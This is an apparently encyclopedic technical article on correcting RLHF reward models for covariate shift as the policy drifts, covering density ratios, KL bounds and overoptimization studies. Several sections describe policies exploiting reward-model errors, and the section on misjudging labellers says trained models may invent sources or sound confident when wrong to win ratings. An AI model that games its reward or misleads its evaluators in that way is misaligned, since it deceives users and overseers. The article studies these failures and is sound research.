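# Covariate shift adaptation for reward models under policy drift

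## Reward models, policy training and covariate shift

Covariate shift adaptation is a group of statistical methods for correcting a predictor when the inputs it receives in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that was trained in good weather and must also work in bad weather. The same problem arises for reward models, which are neural networks that take a prompt and a response and return one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train a reward model on human judgements of a language model's responses, then train the language model further to produce responses that score higher. This changes the responses, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text that people judged. Collecting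 new judgements would help but takes time and money, so covariate shift methods are meant to make better use of the existing ones.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places RLHF within post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. The standard reference version is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

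A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $y_{<j}$ denotes the tokens before the $j$-th. In reinforcement learning, a rule of behaviour such as $\pi$ is called a policy.

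The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and developers train the language model to make those responses more probable. The result is the initial policy, $\pi_0$.

Next, the initial policy generates several responses to the same prompt and a labeller compares them to say which is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with an explanation, and the other advises the student to say only that they were busy. The two responses and the label favouring the polite one form a preference pair. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses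 yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any model of their choices has to allow for noise.

The usual model is due to Bradley and Terry. Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that a labeller perceives each response's true reward plus a random disturbance and picks the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

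$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1.39 gives 80%. To fit a reward model $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, developers replace the output layer of the fine-tuned language model with one that returns a single number, and then minimize the Bradley-Terry loss over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser:

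$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair that the reward model scores 1.39 apart adds 0.22 to the loss before averaging if the order is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Since the loss contains only differences between scores, the data cannot determine their absolute level. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this point in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations average zero.

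The last step is policy optimization. Starting from the initial policy, the language model generates responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy at any point of this process is the current policy, $\pi$. The quantity to maximize is the score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

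$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. The second reason addresses policy drift, the growing difference between the current policy and the initial one. The penalty restrains the policy but does not change the reward model.

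### Covariate shift and the density ratio

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. Lu and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule that assigns labels to them stays the same. In other kinds of shift, the labelling rule changes. For instance, if careless annotators corrupt the training labels, the labelling rule may be different even though the inputs are identical.

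The basic tool is the density ratio, the probability of an input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Writing $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, the following holds for any quantity $f$ that depends on the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,f(x)]$$

The identity holds because $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ multiplied by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is $p_{\text{new}}(x)$. This is useful because the right-hand side needs data only from the old distribution, where the labels are.

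Suppose a policy has two possible replies to a prompt, one brief and one detailed. The initial policy gives the brief reply 80% of the time and the detailed reply 20%. After training, the proportions are reversed. The reward model's error is 0.1 on the brief reply and 0.5 on the detailed one.

| | Brief reply | Detailed reply | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the initial policy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
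| Probability under the current policy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Density ratio | 0.25 | 4 | |
| Error of the reward model | 0.1 | 0.5 | |

The average error on the old responses is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Weighting each term by its density ratio gives the average error under the current policy, 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.42, without using any new responses.

### Inputs, labels and policies

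For a reward model, the input is a prompt together with its response, or with two responses when the task is to predict a preference. The label records which response was preferred. The old input distribution comes from the initial policy and the new one from the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) sets the problem up this way and treats the labellers' preferences as the fixed rule. The assumption is that a given pair of responses has the same probability of receiving each label, whichever policy generated it. This is plausible when labellers see only the text.

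The covariate shift assumption can still fail if the labelling instructions change. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Such a change alters the labelling rule, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct for it.

Prompts can shift as well as responses. The prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers and labellers, while those for policy optimization came from customers alone. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) treats the two shifts separately. The joint density ratio of a prompt and response is the prompt ratio multiplied by the ratio for the response given that prompt. When both sets of prompts have the same distribution, the prompt ratio is one and only policy drift remains.

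In practice, the old distribution also comes from more than a single initial policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised policies, but some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The denominator of the density ratio is then a mixture, with each policy's probability weighted by its share of the data.

### A shift that training itself produces

Bad weather does not depend on the car's vision system. Policy drift does depend on the reward model, because the scores determine where the policy goes. For the penalized objective above, the best possible policy has a known form, which Liu and colleagues write out. Rearranged as a density ratio, it is

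$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{\exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio grows exponentially with the score. In the two-reply example, let the reward model score the detailed reply 1.39 higher than the brief one, and let $\beta$ be 0.5. The odds of a detailed reply then rise by a factor of exp(1.39/0.5), or about 16, which takes them from one in four to four to one. That is exactly the move from 20% to 80%. The calculation does not depend on whether the gap of 1.39 is correct. If labellers were in fact indifferent between the two replies, the policy would move just as far, so the shift carries the policy towards responses with inflated scores as readily as towards good ones.

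*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually run the steps of RLHF one after another, so the reward model is typically inaccurate outside its training distribution, which is where the policy moves. Without labelled data from those regions, the error is also hard to detect during training.

The shift also has no natural end point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the distance between the current and initial policies grew throughout reinforcement learning. Without a penalty on that distance, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Each policy update creates a new target distribution, so a correction computed before the update is slightly out of date after it.

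The density ratio is easier to compute for reward models than in most covariate shift problems. Statisticians usually have to estimate it from samples of the two distributions, but a language model outputs the probability of each token. Anyone who holds both policies can therefore run a response through each, add up the log probabilities and subtract. If the totals are −37 under the current policy and −40 under the initial one, the log ratio is 3 and the density ratio is about 20. The penalty in policy optimization already relies on this calculation. The calculation is not always possible for the labelled data. Some of the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues showed to labellers were written by people, and the probability that a person would write a given summary is unknown. A developer who has the text of the responses but not the model that generated them can't compute the ratio either.

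### Measuring drift and what it costs

The usual measure of policy drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the average log density ratio under the new distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. In the two-reply example it is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log 0.25, or 0.83 nats. Real responses are far too numerous to enumerate, so Lambert describes the standard approximation, which is to sample responses from the current policy and average the difference in log probabilities. Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of scale. In this method, the initial policy generates $n$ responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the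 best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

Weighting also has a cost, which the effective sample size measures. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 labelled responses from the initial policy include 80 brief ones with weight 0.25 and 20 detailed ones with weight 4, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 325. The effective sample size is therefore about 31, meaning the weighted data are roughly as informative as 31 unweighted examples. For large samples, the effective sample size as a fraction of the actual one approaches one over the average squared density ratio under the old distribution. Tang and colleagues use the same average, written as one plus the chi-squared divergence, to bound how far reward-model error can grow under a new policy.

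Overlap means that the responses the current policy produces also occur often enough in the training data. If the initial policy in the example gave the detailed reply only 1% of the time, the density ratio for that reply would be 80. A typical set of 100 responses would contain one detailed reply, and the effective sample size would fall to 1.6. More than a third of such sets would contain no detailed reply, so there would be no labelled example of one to reweight.

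Formally, overlap requires only that the initial policy give nonzero probability to everything the current policy might produce. Ackermann and colleagues observe that ordinary language models satisfy this automatically, since their output layer never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. Tang and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the average squared density ratio be finite. The 1% example meets both conditions, and we can conclude little about a dataset of a fixed size even from the stricter one.

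### The gold reward model

To test whether a correction works, researchers need true quality scores for responses from many stages of training, and human labels on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. When they trained a policy against one of the smaller models, the gold model could score its responses at every stage, so they could observe overoptimization, in which the smaller model's score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

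The set-up suits the study of covariate shift well because the gold model is fixed, so the labelling rule cannot change. It also makes the reward model's task easier than it is in practice. The gold model's labels are consistent, whereas InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and imitating a larger network of the same design may be easier for a small network than imitating people.

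### Three families of tools

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by its density ratio, or a less extreme version of it, so that the average loss on the old data approximates the loss on the new data. Kernel mean matching and density-ratio estimation obtain these weights from samples of the two distributions, without needing the probabilities themselves. Doubly robust estimators combine a density ratio with a model that predicts the outcome. They are consistent (they approach the right answer as data accumulate) if either the ratio or the model is correct.

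## How reward-model error grows as the policy moves

Whether a reward model needs correcting depends on how much its error grows during policy optimization. Most studies estimate this growth indirectly, by scoring the optimized policy with a gold reward model. A few check the reward model's judgements directly on the current policy's responses, and they find less deterioration than the gold scores suggest.

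### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and plotted them against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves, where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and the method:

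$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The best-of-n score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Its formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small drift. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

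Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so the decline came later. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the same divergence doesn't imply the same error under both methods.

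Some of the gap between the two scores would appear even if the reward model stayed equally accurate. If its score is the true quality plus independent noise, selecting high scores also selects positive noise. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of the gain that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the variance of the noise is a quarter that of quality, this share is 80%. It stays constant as selection gets stronger, so noise of this kind slows the gold score's rise but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Covariate shift methods address this part of the problem.

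Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

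$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit, and extra data raise it slowly. If $p$ is one, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by about 37%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The data therefore barely distinguish the first two curves. They did not test reinforcement learning.

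*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model.

### Accuracy on the current policy's responses

A falling gold score shows that optimization went wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the reward model misjudges responses. Ackermann and colleagues define accuracy under the current policy as the share of its response pairs that the reward model and the gold model rank the same way. In their toy problem, the policy chooses points on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward improved early on and then worsened. A network that small can fit only a small region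 well, so the toy problem illustrates how accuracy falls but not how much it falls in language models.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) made the most direct measurement of reward-model error on text in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, using a reward model that their own company built. It has 26 billion parameters and returns the probability that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from other language models, froze it, and used it to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They had the correct answers, so they could check all 25,600 responses that the policy produced over 100 training steps. Throughout the run, the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. The reward model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, was 0.956.

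The reward model's error was larger when the problems changed. In a second run, on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The AUC was 0.89. The choice of prompts was the main cause, because Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the scores on problems of mixed difficulty.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked a frozen critic, a network that scores responses, on batches of 1,024 responses from several training runs. In most runs, the critic's AUC showed no significant trend. In one, it fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, while the share of responses that the policy finished dropped from 36% to 2%. The critic's training data had not covered unfinished responses like these. Even in the runs with no significant AUC trend, the best threshold for separating good responses from bad ones moved between 0.33 and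 0.64.

Moderate drift therefore seems to harm a reward model's ranking of answers less than the level of its scores. The level matters when developers compare scores across prompts or apply a fixed threshold. It's unclear how far the ranking result extends, because Agnihotri and Kapoor's run was short, the answers were either right or wrong, and the reward model was 15 times the size of the policy. Some of Gao and colleagues' reward models had only 3 million parameters and judged open-ended responses.

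Scores can also stop distinguishing between responses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined eight groups of four responses from step 800 of training. A judge with 8 billion parameters and high accuracy on a fixed test set gave nearly the same score to every response in a group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and produced a better policy. The sample is small, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the effect.

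### Why accuracy alone does not make a good teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on preference pairs from the initial policy, from the public dataset UltraFeedback, or from a mixture of the two. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs. The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on pairs from both sources and its reward variance, which is how much its scores vary between the initial policy's responses to the same prompt.

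| Share of prompts with pairs from the initial policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 76.2% accurate on that dataset and 58.7% accurate on the initial policy's responses. The change in distribution probably accounts for less than half of this drop. Responses from a single policy tend to be similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank, and even a reward model trained entirely on them was only 66.0% accurate. The 7.3-point difference between the two models on these responses is a better estimate of the accuracy lost by training on the wrong distribution. These figures are from before any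 reinforcement learning, so they don't include the effect of later drift.

Razin and colleagues then trained policies with each of these reward models and with the gold model itself. They also used an altered gold model that ranked every pair correctly but gave responses very similar scores. This perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across the runs, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold score after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the initial policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. We shouldn't read much into the exact values, because they come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

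This happens because reinforcement learning responds to differences between scores. In the two-reply example, let $p$ be the probability of a detailed reply. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the log odds of that reply is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the two scores. With $p = 0.2$ and a gap of 1.39, the gradient is 0.22. A gap of 0.139 ranks the replies in the same order but gives a gradient of only 0.022. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help if the reward model scores unlikely responses far apart but likely ones almost the same. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a given improvement takes. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by ten.

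Reward-model accuracy matters more as training continues. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

Accuracy on a fixed test set predicts this error poorly. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Reward scores rose steadily during training with both, but one policy collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with successive versions of one judge. A version with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test set produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. They measured quality with a gold model trained on Reddit votes, and their check of a related result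 with a different judge was inconclusive.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. The link between accuracy and results may also be weak because accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm to training and a few even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts accuracy for this. The adjusted measures usually predicted results better, but the correlation could still be weak.

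### A bound on the error

Tang and colleagues approach the problem mathematically and bound the error for any reward model and policy. Let $e$ be the reward model's score for a response minus its true reward, and let $w$ be the density ratio. The KL penalty is the same whichever reward we use, so it cancels, and the error in the policy's estimated value is the average of $e$ under the current policy. Rewriting this as an average over the training distribution gives

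$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]}$$

The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. The other factor depends on the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the old distribution. Density ratios average one under that distribution, so expanding the square shows that $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] = 1 + \chi^2$. The bound is therefore

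$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square training error}$$

In the two-reply example, the root-mean-square training error is 0.241 and the mean squared weight is 3.25. The bound is √3.25 × 0.241 = 0.43, and the actual error under the current policy is 0.42 if the reward model overrates both replies.

### From KL divergence to the multiplier

Researchers usually report the KL divergence, which does not determine the chi-squared divergence in general but does if the log density ratio is normally distributed. That is a plausible approximation for long responses, because their log ratio is a sum over many tokens.

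Let $K$ be the KL divergence. Under the current policy, the mean of log w is $K$ by definition. Call its variance $s^2$. The average of $1/w$ under the current policy is one, for the same reason that the average of $w$ under the initial policy is one. Using the formula for the average of the exponential of a normal variable,

$$1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[e^{-\log w}\big] = e^{-K + s^2/2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad s^2 = 2K$$

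The mean squared weight follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[w] = e^{K + s^2/2} = e^{2K}$$

Its square root is $e^K$, so the multiplier in the bound grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the root-mean-square training error is 0.1:

| KL divergence (nats) | Multiplier | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
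| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 403 | 40 |

The error cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 2.3 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence at about n = 26.

A different distribution of density ratios can only delay the point at which the bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of $w$ under the current policy is at least $e^K$, so the multiplier is at least $e^{K/2}$ and the bound reaches 1 by 4.6 nats at the latest. For best-of-n sampling, the mean squared weight is exactly $n^2/(2n-1)$ when no two responses have the same score, and the bound reaches 1 at about n = 200, or 4.3 nats.

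Experiments go far beyond this range. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling up to about 10 nats. Ackermann and colleagues trained summarization policies to divergences of tens of nats, and their gold model still scored the policies' summaries above the reference summaries in most cases. At 20 nats, the multiplier is at least 22,000.

### Why the actual error can stay moderate

The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst possible relation between the error and the density ratio. The exact error is

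$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e] + \rho\;\mathrm{sd}(w)\;\mathrm{sd}(e)$$

where sd is the standard deviation and $\rho$ the correlation between $w$ and $e$, both under the old distribution. The error matches the bound only if $e$ is exactly proportional to $w$, so that the reward model is most wrong precisely where the policy has increased probabilities most. In the normal case at 6 nats, the standard deviation of $w$ is about 403. If $e$ averages zero on the training data with a standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation of 0.001 produces an error of 0.04. A correlation of 0.025 already produces an error of about 1, the largest possible.

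Much of the drift may not affect the error. Suppose the policy learns to open every response with a greeting that the initial policy used 1% of the time. This change alone adds 4.6 nats of drift and makes the multiplier ten times larger. If the greeting affects neither the reward model's score nor the true quality, the error doesn't change.

Treating the correlation as random would be too optimistic, though, because optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates. This pushes the correlation upwards by an amount that the bound does not determine.

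### Low training error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies how reward-model error affects regret, the difference between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the trained policy obtains. It proves that a sufficiently low error on the data distribution guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a policy with high regret.

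For example, suppose the initial policy gives 100 responses with equal probability. The reward model correctly scores 99 of them, which each have a true reward of 0.9. The last has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The root-mean-square training error is only 0.1, yet a policy that maximizes the score always gives the bad response, and its regret is 0.9. The density ratio of that response is 100, so Tang and colleagues' multiplier is 10 and their bound is 1, which equals the reward model's error under the new policy.

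A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The best policy for the penalized objective gives the bad response 2.7% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1, and 99.6% of the time with a strength of 0.01. Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist under this kind of regularization.

Their guarantee of low regret is also hard to use for text. In the example, each response has a probability of 1%, so reducing the root-mean-square error to 0.01 would limit the error on any single response to 0.1. But a response with a log probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the reward model were completely wrong about it, the mean squared error would rise by only that amount, which is far too little for any test set to detect.

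## When reweighting the training data can correct the error

Reweighting old preference pairs can make a reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses, but only if several conditions hold. Labellers must judge new responses by the same rule as old ones. The reward model must be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces that rule. Changing the weights on the pairs must also change the model that training produces. Researchers disagree about whether large neural networks are misspecified, and experiments show that these weights can end up having no effect on what such networks learn.

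### A fixed labelling rule

Weights change how much a labelled pair counts in training, but they leave its label as it was. Let $x$ be a prompt with two responses and $\ell$ the label. The density ratio for the pair and its label together is

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x,\ell)}{p_{\text{old}}(x,\ell)} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\ell \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(\ell \mid x)}$$

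The last factor is one under covariate shift, but it changes if a developer hires annotators with different standards or rewrites the guidelines. Suppose that labellers used to prefer a detailed reply to a brief one in 80% of comparisons, and that under new guidelines they do so in 40%. The right weight is then 0.5 for each pair that the detailed reply won and 3 for each pair that the brief reply won. To calculate these weights, the developer needs new labels to find the 40% figure, because the two policies' probabilities contain no information about it. Lu and colleagues call a change in both the inputs and the labelling rule a full-distribution shift, and they consider validation data from the new distribution essential for correcting it.

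The two kinds of change are easy to confuse when developers collect preferences in rounds, because both the policy and the guidelines may change between rounds. Developers can check by having the current labellers judge a sample of the old pairs again. If they disagree with the old labels more often than labellers normally disagree with one another, the rule has changed.

### Labellers who misjudge new responses

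The labelling rule can also stay the same and still be wrong about the responses that a new policy produces. Let $r$ be the reward model's score, $h$ the score that would reproduce the labellers' choices, and $q$ the true quality of the response. The error is

$$r - q = (r - h) + (h - q)$$

Weighting can reduce only the first part. For example, suppose that 1% of the initial policy's answers cite an invented source, and 30% of the current policy's answers do. Labellers have no time to check sources, and they prefer an answer with an invented source to one without 70% of the time. This preference is the same for both policies' answers, so the covariate shift assumption holds exactly. If the policies differ in nothing else, a pair in which only one answer has an invented source gets a weight of about 21. The weighted reward model learns the labellers' mistake more accurately than the unweighted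 one, because these pairs count for more in its training. A policy trained on the weighted model's scores may then invent more sources.

There is reason to think policies find such weaknesses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists misled evaluators among the method's basic difficulties, and notes that the resulting language models can sound confident when they are wrong, which can earn them better ratings. This problem can't appear in experiments with a gold reward model, because they set $h$ equal to $q$. A correction that succeeds in these experiments has reduced only the gap between the reward model and its labeller.

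### Why misspecification matters

Even when the labellers' rule is the right target, a reward model may not need weights to learn it. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed when weights matter for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is maximum likelihood, because the loss is the average negative log probability of the labels.

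The reasoning is short. Write $p(\ell \mid x)$ for the labellers' rule and $p_\theta(\ell \mid x)$ for the model. The expected loss on any one input is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[-\log p_\theta(\ell \mid x)\big] = H(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The term $H(x)$ measures the noise in the labels and does not depend on the parameters. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the model matches the rule. If some parameters $\theta^*$ reproduce the rule, their divergence is zero on every input. Tian (2024) concludes in *Lecture 3* that $\theta^*$ minimizes the average loss under both the old and the new input distributions. With enough data, unweighted training finds $\theta^*$.

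If no parameters let the model reproduce the true rule, fitting some inputs better means fitting others worse, and the input distribution determines which inputs matter most. Unweighted training then converges to the best fit for the old distribution, and weighted training to the best fit for the new one. Shimodaira also showed that when some parameters do reproduce the rule, both methods approach the same answer, but weighting does harm because the weighted estimate has higher variance in large samples.

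### An example with response length

Suppose the true reward depends only on length and equals $4x - x^2$, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words. The reward rises to a maximum of 4 at 200 words, then falls to 0 at 400 words. The reward model is a straight line, so it cannot represent both the rise and the fall.

Let the policy's response lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. (This ignores the small probability of a negative length.) The slope of the line with the lowest average squared error is the covariance of length and reward divided by the variance of length:

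$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,4x - x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{4s^2 - 2ms^2}{s^2} = 4 - 2m$$

The line has a slope of +2 when the mean length is 100 words, so longer responses score higher, and a slope of −2 when the mean is 300 words, so they score lower. The rule is the same in both cases, and the two lines would differ even with unlimited data. The table shows a policy with a standard deviation of 50 words as its mean length grows.

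| Mean length of responses | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 2.75 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Average score from the line fitted at 100 words | 2.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| Slope of the line after correct reweighting | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The original line's score keeps rising while the true reward rises and then falls, which is the pattern of overoptimization. Reweighting corrects the direction of training because the slope of the reweighted line equals the derivative of the average true reward. That average is $4m - m^2 - s^2$, and its derivative with respect to the mean length $m$ is $4 - 2m$. A policy that adjusts its mean length in small steps, with correct reweighting after each, will settle at a mean of 200 words.

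The reweighted line still mispredicts individual responses. Its root-mean-square error is 0.35 under each of these policies because a straight line cannot fit a curve. Weighting selects the best available line for the current policy but does not make the reward model more expressive. A Bradley-Terry fit to preference pairs gives slightly shallower slopes with the same signs.

A quadratic reward model needs no reweighting because it can represent the true rule. With enough data, it recovers the coefficients 4 and −1 from responses of any average length.

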